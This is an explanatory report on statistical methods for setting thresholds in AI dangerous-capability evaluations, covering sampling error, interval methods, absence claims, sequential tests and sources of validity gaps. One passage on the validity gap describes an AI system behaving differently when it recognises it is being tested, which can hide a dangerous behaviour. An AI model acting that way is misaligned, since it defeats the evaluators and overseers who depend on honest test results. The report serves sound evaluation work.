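# Sampling Error and Model Uncertainty in Setting Thresholds for AI Capability Evaluations

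## What a capability threshold decides, and the two kinds of uncertainty in it

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that an evaluator gives to an AI system to find out how well it can do a certain kind of work. Much of this testing serves only to compare products, but developers and government institutes also test for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Many leading developers have published safety frameworks that tie such tests to action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these frameworks as sets of if-then commitments. For example, if an AI system turns out to give novices real help in making and using weapons of mass destruction, the developer tightens its security, restricts how people can use the system and monitors that use in real time.

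The threshold is the "if" part. A developer that wrongly concludes that its AI system is below the threshold may release something dangerous without the protections its own policy requires. The opposite mistake wastes money and time and keeps a useful product from people who would have done no harm with it. Evaluators therefore need to know what they can conclude from a score, and specialists are not confident about that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that current tests "are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved questions how far anyone can rely on capability assessments for decisions about risk.

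### From a score to expected harm

People worry about the harm a capable AI system could help cause, but tests measure that harm only indirectly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits harm directly. In US aviation, for instance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold limits what the AI system can do. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, but they judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions. They recommend using risk thresholds when setting capability thresholds, then deciding mainly by the capability thresholds. A risk model connects the two by mapping the pathways from an AI system's abilities to harm.

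Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give the simplest version of that bridge. For each kind of attack,

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

The harm that AI adds is the difference between this product with AI assistance and without it, summed over all kinds of attack. A capability test is mostly evidence about the middle factor, the success rate. If the other two factors stay the same, expected harm rises in proportion to the success rate.

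Even for the middle factor, a test is only a proxy. The main indicator that Anterola and colleagues use is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from the same month, did so in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues caution that such figures do not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The test may overstate real-world success because the simulation gives the AI system a fixed way into the network, while a real attacker has to find one. It may also understate success, because results improve with the computing budget. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, so an attacker with more money than the evaluator might do considerably better than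 the test result.

The end of the chain is no more certain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They present their other settings as illustrative.

### The danger level and the pass mark

Evaluators need to distinguish two meanings of "threshold". The first is the danger level, the real-world capability at which stricter safeguards become necessary. It can be defined without reference to any test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve company policies by the evaluation group METR, uses "capability thresholds" in this sense, for the points at which particular abilities would pose severe risk and call for new protections. Google DeepMind (2024) uses "critical capability levels" for the minimum capability an AI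 system must have to play a part in severe harm.

The other is the pass mark, the highest score on a particular test at which the evaluator will still conclude that the AI system has not reached the danger level. If the evaluator changes the tasks, the number of attempts or the computing budget, the pass mark may have to change too, even though the danger is the same. Google DeepMind's framework makes this distinction by pairing its critical levels with "early warning evaluations", which are meant to alert the company before an AI system reaches those levels. Google DeepMind (2025) still bases its risk assessments on these evaluations.

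An invented case makes the difference concrete. An AI system attempts 100 independent test tasks, once each, and solves 12. Strict safeguards become necessary if its success rate in real use is 20% or more. (Real policies are seldom so obliging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds.)

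A cautious pass mark has to be below the danger level, even when the test represents real use perfectly. Suppose the danger level is 20% and the test has 100 tasks. An AI system whose true rate is exactly 20% would still solve 19 or fewer in about 46% of such tests, through luck alone, so a pass mark of 19 would often let it through. How far below the danger level the pass mark should be depends on how much doubt there is about the score, and on what kind of doubt it is.

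### Two meanings of "model"

People who work on AI use "model" to mean the trained program, while statisticians use it to mean a set of assumptions about how data came about. The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, defined a model as a set of structures, each a fully specified mechanism that could have produced the observations. The two senses now appear together. For example, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a statistical model for measuring how well large language models perform. A reader can therefore easily mistake "model uncertainty" for doubt about the AI, or even for the AI's uncertainty about its own answers.

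In this report, "AI system" means the trained program together with its tools, and "measurement model" means the assumptions used to get from test scores to a claim about real use. "Model uncertainty" is uncertainty about which measurement model, or which evaluation, is valid.

Every evaluator has a measurement model, including those who have never written one down. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a benchmark score is already an inference, since nobody can treat it as evidence of capability without some theory of what being capable means. The theory behind most published scores comes from the testing of people. It holds that

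observed score = true score + random error,

with an error that averages out to zero. If that is right, the evaluator need only count correct answers and collect enough of them. Jo and Wilson think AI systems break the assumption. How someone phrases a question, which settings the system runs on and what else is in its context can all shift performance in a regular way, and they add a separate term for each of these shifts. The random error shrinks as the evaluator averages over more answers. A shift that is the same in every run does not.

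### The doubt that unlimited testing would leave

Sampling error, which statisticians also call estimation uncertainty, comes from the finite number of tasks and attempts. It shrinks as the evaluator adds more of them. Model uncertainty is whatever doubt would remain even if the evaluator could extend the test forever with the same instructions, tools, computing budget and grading.

NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions. Running the same 100 tasks a million times would measure only the first. To remove all sampling error, the thought experiment's repetitions of "the same evaluation" have to include fresh tasks from the same source as well as fresh attempts.

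The experiment goes back to Koopmans. Suppose an economist wants to use a long record of prices and quantities sold to learn how buyers respond to price. Each point in the record is where a supply curve and a demand curve crossed, and both curves keep shifting for unobserved reasons, so many different pairs of slopes fit the points equally well. Koopmans assumed, while admitting it was unrealistic, that the number of observations could grow indefinitely, and found that the economist still could not tell which pair was correct. He distinguished between inference from finite samples and what he called identification, the study of what would remain impossible to infer even with unlimited observations.

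A different kind of information, such as a record of rainfall, does help the economist. If rainfall affects supply through the harvest but doesn't affect what buyers want, the economist can use that record to estimate the demand curve precisely, given a large enough sample. Koopmans added that this holds only if the assumption about rainfall is true.

Manski (2020), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, quotes Koopmans's passage and applies the idea to decisions. A state is one full description of how things may really be, and the state space is the set of all states that the decision maker thinks possible. Unlimited data can shrink the state space by eliminating the states that would not have produced them. Strictly speaking, a finite sample cannot, because an AI system able to solve half of all such tasks might still, by extraordinary bad luck, solve only 12 of 100. Statisticians deal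 with this by accepting a small, stated risk of error, and by and large that works well. Identification problems have no such routine remedy, and Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, writes that they are "often" the dominant difficulty in empirical research.

The cyber test has both kinds of uncertainty. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives an exact 95% interval for its completion rate of about 3% to 56%. A few hundred more attempts would remove most of this sampling error. Anterola and colleagues also point out that an AI system that fails every time on a budget of 100 million tokens may succeed on a larger one. Even ten thousand more attempts at 100 million tokens would not show whether it would.

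The budget is one part of elicitation, which is an evaluator's effort to bring out an AI system's full ability through prompts, tools, training and computing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weak elicitation can make an evaluator underestimate what a system can do. It also separates two questions that bear on model uncertainty: whether the evaluation measures the ability it is supposed to measure (construct validity), and whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones (external validity). An evaluation can lack either kind of validity and still give consistent results.

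### Twelve out of a hundred

The invented AI system solved 12 of 100 tasks. Its test rate, meaning the rate it would show if the test were repeated endlessly, could differ from 12%. The usual upper bound is the test rate at which the system would solve 12 or fewer tasks only 5% of the time. Higher rates would make such a low result even rarer. Here the bound is about 18.7%, which statisticians call the one-sided 95% upper limit. This is below the danger level of 20%, so the system passes by this calculation.

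If the evaluator had unlimited data and the test rate settled at exactly 12%, there would be no sampling error. The validity gap, which is the difference between the test rate and the rate in real use, would remain. In this example, the real rate may lie anywhere from 3 percentage points below the test rate to 15 above it. It could be lower because test tasks are tidier than real ones, or higher because determined users bring out abilities that the evaluator missed. The range extends further upward because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes most evaluations of AI risk as biased towards underestimating the worst case.

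The real rate, then, may be anywhere from 9% to 27%. This is the identified range, which is the set of all values that would remain possible even with unlimited data from the same test. The danger level falls inside it, so whether to impose strict safeguards is still open. If the number of attempts and the harm per success are fixed, expected harm is three times as high at 27% as at 9%.

Both calculations are correct, but the upper limit of 18.7% applies to the rate on the test, while the danger level of 20% applies to the rate in real use. An evaluator who compares the two directly assumes that the real rate exceeds the test rate by less than 1.3 points. Nothing in the 100 results supports that assumption, and a bigger test would not make it safer to leave unexamined. If the AI system solved 1,200 of 10,000 tasks, the upper limit would drop to about 12.5% and the result would look far more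 reassuring, but the real rate could still exceed the test rate by up to 15 points.

Leaving the question open does not show that the model is dangerous, though, and the real rate may well be 10%. The identified range has no probabilities attached, so without further assumptions there is no reason to think its middle is more likely than its ends. The evaluator needs a decision rule to choose between planning for the worst value in the range and weighing the values against each other. More data from the same test will not settle that choice.

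### Why "aleatoric" and "epistemic" draw a different line

Writers on uncertainty more often divide it into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcomes, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Because sampling error comes from chance, it may seem natural to call it aleatoric and to call model uncertainty epistemic.

Both kinds of uncertainty in a capability evaluation are epistemic, because the test rate and the validity gap are fixed numbers that the evaluator does not know. Whether the AI system will solve the next task it meets is aleatoric. An evaluator who knew for certain that the real rate was 15% still could not predict that outcome, but would not need to, because the danger level is defined in terms of the rate.

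The common description of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind makes matters worse because it doesn't specify what would reduce it. Another thousand tasks from the same source would reduce the sampling error but not the validity gap. A study that compared test scores with results in real use might narrow that gap considerably, even without adding test tasks. Koopmans's thought experiment is more useful to an evaluator with a limited budget because it specifies which data would be unlimited.

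## Measuring the sampling error of a fixed evaluation

Before putting an error bar on a score of 12 out of 100, an evaluator has to decide which rate the 12% estimates. NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the rate on these 100 tasks alone, from generalized accuracy, the rate over all tasks like them. Occasionally only the particular tasks matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with a public list of questions. But no real attacker will face the evaluator's 100 tasks, so a decision about safeguards nearly always requires generalized accuracy.

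Generalized accuracy also needs a wider interval, because the estimate depends on which tasks were selected for the test. Suppose the AI system has a 60% chance of solving each task in one fifth of the population and no chance on the others, which comes to 12% overall. A test of 100 tasks might easily include 15 or 25 solvable tasks instead of 20, and the score depends on that number as well as on how the attempts at those tasks turn out. The variation from task selection matters for estimating accuracy on the population, but not for estimating accuracy on these 100 tasks. This distinction affects real conclusions, as NIST found pairs of language models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

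### Differences between tasks and luck within a task

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives each kind of luck its own term. With n tasks and K attempts at each,

variance of the score = (between-task variance + within-task variance ÷ K) ÷ n.

An AI system has a success rate, x, on each task. The between-task variance measures how widely these rates spread around their average. The within-task variance is the average of x(1 − x) across tasks. Tasks that the system solves half the time add the most to this average, and tasks that it always or never solves add nothing. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the score and the true rate.

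In the case just described, the between-task variance is 0.0576 and the within-task variance is 0.048. The evaluator can then work out what different designs would achieve:

| Design | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 attempt each | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 attempts each | 2.6 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 tasks, unlimited attempts | 2.4 points | 0 |
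| 500 tasks, 1 attempt each | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |

Five hundred attempts give a much more precise estimate of generalized accuracy when spread over 500 tasks than over 100. But new tasks are often much more expensive than new attempts, so repeating tasks can be worth the money up to a point. Miller advises adding attempts only until the within-task variance divided by K, the number of attempts per task, is small compared with the between-task variance. If the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, making two attempts at every task instead of one cuts the variance of the estimate by a third, and making four cuts it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

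Miller advises against trying to eliminate within-task variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters an AI system's answers. At zero temperature, the system may always solve a task it used to solve 60% of the time and never solve one it used to solve 40% of the time. The variance then moves from within tasks to between tasks, where more attempts at each task no longer reduce it. In one of Miller's examples, the between-task variance triples. The average score can also shift, in which case the evaluator has measured a different system from the one people will use.

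Another shortcut is to run the whole test several times and report how much the score varies between runs. Wang points out that this measures only the random variation within tasks, because the tasks never change, and criticises the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals on this method.

With one attempt per task, as in the running example, the evaluator cannot tell how the variance divides, because the total is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056 whatever the split. Not knowing the split may matter more than the error bar. Suppose an attacker can try each task ten times and needs to succeed only once. An AI system with a 60% chance on a fifth of the tasks and none on the rest would succeed on about 20% of tasks, while one with a 12% chance on every task would succeed on about 72%, even though both have an expected score of 12% on a single pass.

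In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) estimate such repeated-attempt rates from a small number of attempts. They fit one distribution to the success rates of all the tasks instead of estimating each task's rate separately. Using five attempts per task to predict performance over 60, they cut the average error on one collection of competition mathematics problems from 12.9 points to 4.8. On a test with 30 tasks, their 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide, because the intervals include the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

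### Related tasks and paired comparisons

Most later work on error bars for AI evaluations extends or disputes Miller's formulas. Adoption of statistical methods in practice has been slower, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* describes it as uneven. When the AI system attempts each task once and either solves it or doesn't, the standard error reduces to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. A score of 12 out of 100 has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 5.6% to 18.4% (1.96 standard errors either way).

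This formula treats every task as a separate piece of evidence, but tasks often come in groups, such as several questions about one text or several attacks on one simulated network. An AI system that solves one task in a group is more likely to solve the others. To correct for this, Miller multiplies the two deviations from the average score for every pair of tasks in the same group, sums these products, divides the sum by n², and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. If results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. If the system always solves either all or none of the tasks in a group, each group counts as a single task.

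The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller's corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the corrected error was only 10% larger.

Dependence between tasks could also reverse the result of the running example. If the 100 tasks had consisted of four tasks on each of 25 networks, and the AI system had solved all four on three networks and none on the others, the score would still be 12%, but the evidence would amount to 3 successes out of 25. The one-sided 95% upper limit would rise from 18.7% to about 28%, well above the danger level.

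Miller also recommends a paired comparison when two AI systems attempt the same tasks. The evaluator subtracts one system's score from the other's on each task and computes the standard error of those differences. Tasks that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels:

variance of the difference = variance of A's score + variance of B's score − 2 × their covariance.

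If the two scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this is half the variance of an unpaired comparison. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, which is a slip in the arithmetic. It carries over into a sample-size calculation: detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 727 tasks on Miller's assumptions, not 969.)

Wang measured how much pairing helps, using results from more than 100,000 pairs of language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 percentage points before an unpaired test can distinguish them. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and combining pairing with many attempts per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. The extra attempts help this much because pairing has already removed most of the variation due to problem difficulty, leaving mainly random variation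 between attempts at the same problem.

Comparing two systems' scores task by task is useful when a developer wants to know whether a new AI system is more capable than an older one it has already judged safe. It doesn't help show whether a single system scores below 20%, because a fixed number has no individual task scores to compare against, so the variation in task difficulty doesn't cancel out.

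### When the normal approximation fails

The interval from 5.6% to 18.4% relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often small because they require expensive tasks and expert grading. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how accurate this approximation is for small tests.

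They simulated the tests so that they would know the true success rates. In the basic experiment, they drew 100 true rates evenly from between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), making 80,000 simulated tests, and they repeated the experiment five times. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. A 95% interval should do so 95% of the time. Normal-approximation intervals did so 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks, and less often with fewer tasks. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results and which METR uses for some of its estimates, also fell short of 95%.

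The shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 tasks is an average over all success rates, and the approximation is worst near 0% and 100%. If an AI system fails every task, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies certainty. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often get scores close to zero, where this error understates the risk.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval still uses the normal curve, but it includes the true rates compatible with the observed score, calculating the standard error at each possible rate rather than at the score itself. Their Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates on the results. After S successes in N tasks, the rate follows a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, whose percentiles any statistics package can calculate. They favor the exact (Clopper–Pearson)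 interval less because, although it comes directly from binomial probabilities, it is usually wider than necessary. The extra width is a fairly minor drawback for an evaluator who is mainly worried about missing a danger.

The one-sided 95% upper limits for three possible results show where the choice matters:

| Method | 12 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 17.3% | 4.3% | 0% |
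| Wilson | 18.4% | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 18.5% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Exact | 18.7% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

At 12 of 100, every method leads to the same decision for a danger level of 20%. At 2 of 100, an evaluator with a danger level of 5% would clear the AI system only by using the normal approximation. More reliable approximations can also mislead at low rates. *Get Global Guarantees (2025)* reports that the Agresti–Coull method, another common adjustment, can overstate the evidence in small samples where the exact test remains conservative.

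The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method starts from. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. Their results also cast doubt on Miller's correction for grouped tasks when the test is small. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups had the right coverage at every test size.

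### Fitting all systems and tasks together

NIST proposes a more ambitious method, the generalized linear mixed model, which is routine in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. In its simplest form,

log-odds of success = overall average + effect of the AI system + effect of the task.

The evaluator fits one statistical model to the results of many AI systems and treats the task effects as random draws from a distribution, usually a normal one. Every system's answers then help to estimate how hard each task is.

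NIST tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but the intervals were narrower than those from either simple averaging or averaging over repeated attempts.

The mixed model's extra precision depends on extra assumptions, and NIST claims it only for models that are "well specified", meaning that their form suits the data. If a fifth of the tasks are solvable and the rest are impossible, their difficulties don't look much like a normal curve, and a mixed model that assumes a normal curve might give an interval that is too narrow. Unlike plain averaging, the method offers some ways to check its assumptions.

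It also shows whether an evaluator should add more attempts or more questions. The language models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". On the penguin questions they were more consistent from one attempt to the next, but the questions differed more from one another. More attempts would therefore improve the estimate more on "Formal Fallacies", while the estimate on "Penguins in a Table" would improve mostly with new questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, so an evaluator can't safely rely on human judgement to pick tasks that are hard for AI.

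### Claims that a capability is absent

A single success shows that an AI system can do a task, but it is harder to show that the system can't do it at a rate that matters. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) treat this harder problem as a one-sided hypothesis test. The test puts the burden of proof on the claim of absence: the evaluator assumes that the success rate is at or above the threshold, and rejects that assumption only if it would make a result with so few successes improbable, usually with a limit of 5%.

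For a danger level of 20% and 100 independent tasks, the exact test allows at most 13 successes. An AI system whose true success rate is 20% would score that low 4.7% of the time. The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided limit can change the result, because the top of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% limit. For 12 successes in 100 tasks, the exact 97.5% limit is 20.02%, just above the danger level, whereas the one-sided 95% limit is 18.7%. An evaluator who picks between them after seeing the score loses the error guarantee.

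The arithmetic is simplest when the AI system never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, it fails n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, this probability falls below 5% once n reaches 59, so after 59 trials without a success, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Concluding that it is below 1% takes 299 trials. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit. Doctors have long used this "rule of three" to put an upper limit on the risk of complications that haven't occurred yet, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities (2026)* traces the warning that zero events do not mean zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

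These are minimum numbers, and a test that uses only the minimum will often be inconclusive. An AI system with a true rate of 1% is well below the 5% threshold, but it will succeed at least once in 59 trials, and so fail the test, about 45% of the time. The probability that a test clears a system that is below the threshold is its power. In the 100-task test with 13 successes allowed, power is 88% for a true rate of 10%, 69% for 12% and only 35% for 15%. With 400 tasks, power for a true rate of 15% would be about 82%. Developers have a commercial reason to want high power, since low power leads to strict safeguards on systems that don't need them.

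Rare events require very large samples. Establishing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a success. The same arithmetic applies to harmful outputs, which Kaur (2026) examines in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the odds that the true rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur checked eight public test suites and judged them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

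Kaur proposes a more discriminating test instead of a bigger one. In an illustrative case, a skilled team would break a dangerous system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed attempt by that team would shift the odds by a factor of nine toward the system being safe. This calculation requires knowing both percentages, which are much harder to establish than a count of failures.

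Sequential testing can save trials without changing the tasks. An evaluator who kept checking an ordinary test and stopped at the first favourable moment would clear dangerous systems more than 5% of the time. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s, allows for the repeated checking. The evaluator chooses a dangerous rate p₀ and a lower rate p₁, and after every attempt updates a running total, for which *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression (2026)* gives the formula:

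total = successes × ln(p₁/p₀) + failures × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

With p₀ = 20% and p₁ = 10%, each failed attempt adds 0.12 to the running total and each success subtracts 0.69. Suppose the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of clearing a system at 20% and a 20% risk of not clearing one at 10%. Testing then stops when the total reaches 2.77, with a verdict of "below the danger level", or when it drops to −1.56, with the opposite verdict. Twenty-four failures in a row would clear the system. A run with 12 successes in 100 attempts that had not crossed either line would stand at 2.05, and testing would continue.

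Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that their sequential procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. The saving depends on p₁, and there is often no principled way to choose it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk (2025)*, a paper on testing automated cars, calls one such choice arbitrary and notes that it greatly affects the amount of testing. It adds that the error rates are exact only if the true rate equals p₀ or p₁. A system above p₀ is even less likely to be cleared than one at p₀, which makes this limitation less serious.

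Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities at once, which makes a false clearance more likely. If an AI system were exactly at the danger level for ten capabilities, ten independent tests with a 5% error rate would wrongly clear at least one of them up to 40% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections. Bonferroni's divides the 5% error rate by the number of capabilities, so testing ten raises the number of clean trials needed for a 5% threshold from 59 to 104. Simes's method, which is less strict, sorts the p-values (the probabilities of results at least as favourable if the capability were at the threshold) and compares them with a limit that rises from the smallest p-value to the largest.

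A developer needs a correction if it relaxes safeguards for each capability separately, but not if it relaxes them only when all ten tests rule out a dangerous capability, because the test for any one dangerous capability already has at most a 5% chance of missing it.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims. A test with 20 trials, for example, cannot support a claim that the success rate is below 10%, because the upper confidence limit is about 14% even if the model fails every trial.

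### The population behind the interval

All these methods assume that the tasks are a random sample from the population the evaluator wants to measure. Miller states this assumption explicitly, treating the test questions as random draws from an infinite "super-population" of questions. Nobody has a list of all possible network attacks to sample from, so people write the tasks or collect them from existing sources, and they leave out those that are too expensive to set up or too hard to grade.

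The population that an evaluation samples from includes test conditions as well as tasks. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fitted mixed models to 22 agent benchmarks, with an additional term for the scaffold, the software that lets a language model use tools and take actions. On benchmarks where few scaffolds had been tried, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a ranking of the underlying language models by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

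An evaluator can compute a correct interval from whatever tasks are available. If a computer can grade all of those tasks automatically, the interval describes the AI system's success rate only on tasks of that kind. How closely that rate matches the system's success rate in real use depends on the tasks' validity.

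## Finding the errors that more test runs cannot remove

Repeating a test cannot reveal its validity gap (the real rate minus the test rate), but other kinds of measurement sometimes can. The gap has six common causes, which differ in whether they raise or lower the score and in how well their size can be limited.

| Source of the gap | Effect on the score | What reveals it | Can an evaluator bound it? |
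|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks miss part of the danger | Either way | Comparing the tasks with a list of what real attempts involve | Yes, given the share of real attempts that is missing |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Retesting with better tools, more training and a larger budget | Only from below |
| The system recognises the test | Usually too low | Matched tasks in test-like and realistic settings | Only if the realistic settings are convincing |
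| Contamination | Too high | New, unpublished tasks of the same difficulty | Roughly, from the drop in score |
| Grading errors | Either way | Regrading a random sample by hand | Yes, from the grader's error rates |
| The step from test success to real harm | Either way | Trials with real users | In part, for the conditions of the trial |

The danger level in the running example is already a success rate in real use, so the example leaves out the step from that rate to real harm. The number of attempts and the harm per success matter earlier, when someone sets the danger level.

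### Tasks that leave out part of the danger

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some artificial tasks, such as questions about invented conversations. Only 7.0% relied entirely on random sampling from a defined space of tasks, while 12.3% used whatever data was available. Evidence of construct validity was offered for 53.4%. Only 16.0% addressed sampling error by using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

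These are mostly ordinary capability benchmarks, so the figures may not carry over to tests for dangerous abilities. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Omissions can be unintentional. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems are written with numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark made of them is a poor test of arithmetic with large numbers, which is harder for language models.

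If an evaluator can say how much is missing, there is a firm bound. Suppose that a share w of real attempts involves work the test leaves out, and that the test is accurate for the rest. Then

real rate = (1 − w) × test rate + w × success rate on the missing work.

The success rate on the missing work could be anything from 0% to 100%. With a test rate of 12% and w = 10%, the real rate is therefore between 10.8% and 20.8%. Leaving out a tenth of the danger could, by itself, put the real rate above the danger level of 20%. This range is always as wide as w, whatever the score, and only adding tasks of the missing kind can narrow it. Estimating w is hard because evaluators will not count a line of attack as missing if they never thought of it. People who did not help write the test are more likely to notice the omission.

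### Weak elicitation and recognised tests

Refusals can lower a score just as poor prompts or a small budget can, which is a reason to test a version of the model without safeguards. Evaluators can check for weak elicitation by trying harder on the same tasks, but this gives only a lower limit on how much it reduced the score. If a week's extra work raises the score from 12% to 19%, the first score was at least 7 points too low, and another week might raise it further. A plateau would be reassuring, but results on the cyber test that Anterola and colleagues used had not reached one.

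Real users may also get less out of an AI system than the evaluator did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of on-screen problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), yet the models alone often outperformed the novices using them. A test of the AI system alone could therefore overstate what an average novice would achieve with it and understate what a skilled user would. The definition of the danger level should specify which users count, because that determines the direction of the error.

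An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Evaluation Differential* that a single average score cannot reveal this difference, however many runs go into it, so an evaluator has to compare matched tasks in test-like and realistic settings. In their worked example, a system shows a dangerous behaviour in 5% of tests, below the limit of 10%, but if testing suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

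### Contamination and grading errors

Contamination means that the AI system was exposed to the test tasks or their answers before the test, usually in its training data. The score is then too high because part of it reflects memory. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists contamination among the main reasons for caution about high scores. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes prior exposure more likely. A drop in score on new tasks of equal difficulty gives a rough estimate of how much contamination raised the score.

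In a single test of a dangerous capability, an inflated score leads at worst to unnecessary safeguards. The error is more serious when developers clear a new system by comparing it with an old one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among leading developers, describes "relative" assessments, in which a new system may pass because it scores consistently lower than one the developer already considers safe. If contamination had inflated the old system's score, the new one would look safer than it is.

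Grading errors can go either way:

score = true rate × share of successes accepted + (1 − true rate) × share of failures accepted.

A grader that accepts every success and 5% of failures would turn a true success rate of 7.4% into a score of 12%. A grader that rejects every failure but misses a fifth of the successes would turn 15% into 12%. When scores are low, wrongly accepted failures matter most because most answers are failures. An evaluator who regrades separate random samples of accepted and rejected answers can estimate both kinds of error and correct for them. This requires the second grader to be right, which is a fairly strong assumption for long, open-ended work.

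### A trial with real users

Sometimes a score passes the checks as valid but no longer helps the evaluator answer the question. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the best systems' scores were too close together to tell the systems apart. Anthropic (2026) described a related "zone of ambiguity" for biological risk. Its AI systems passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high.

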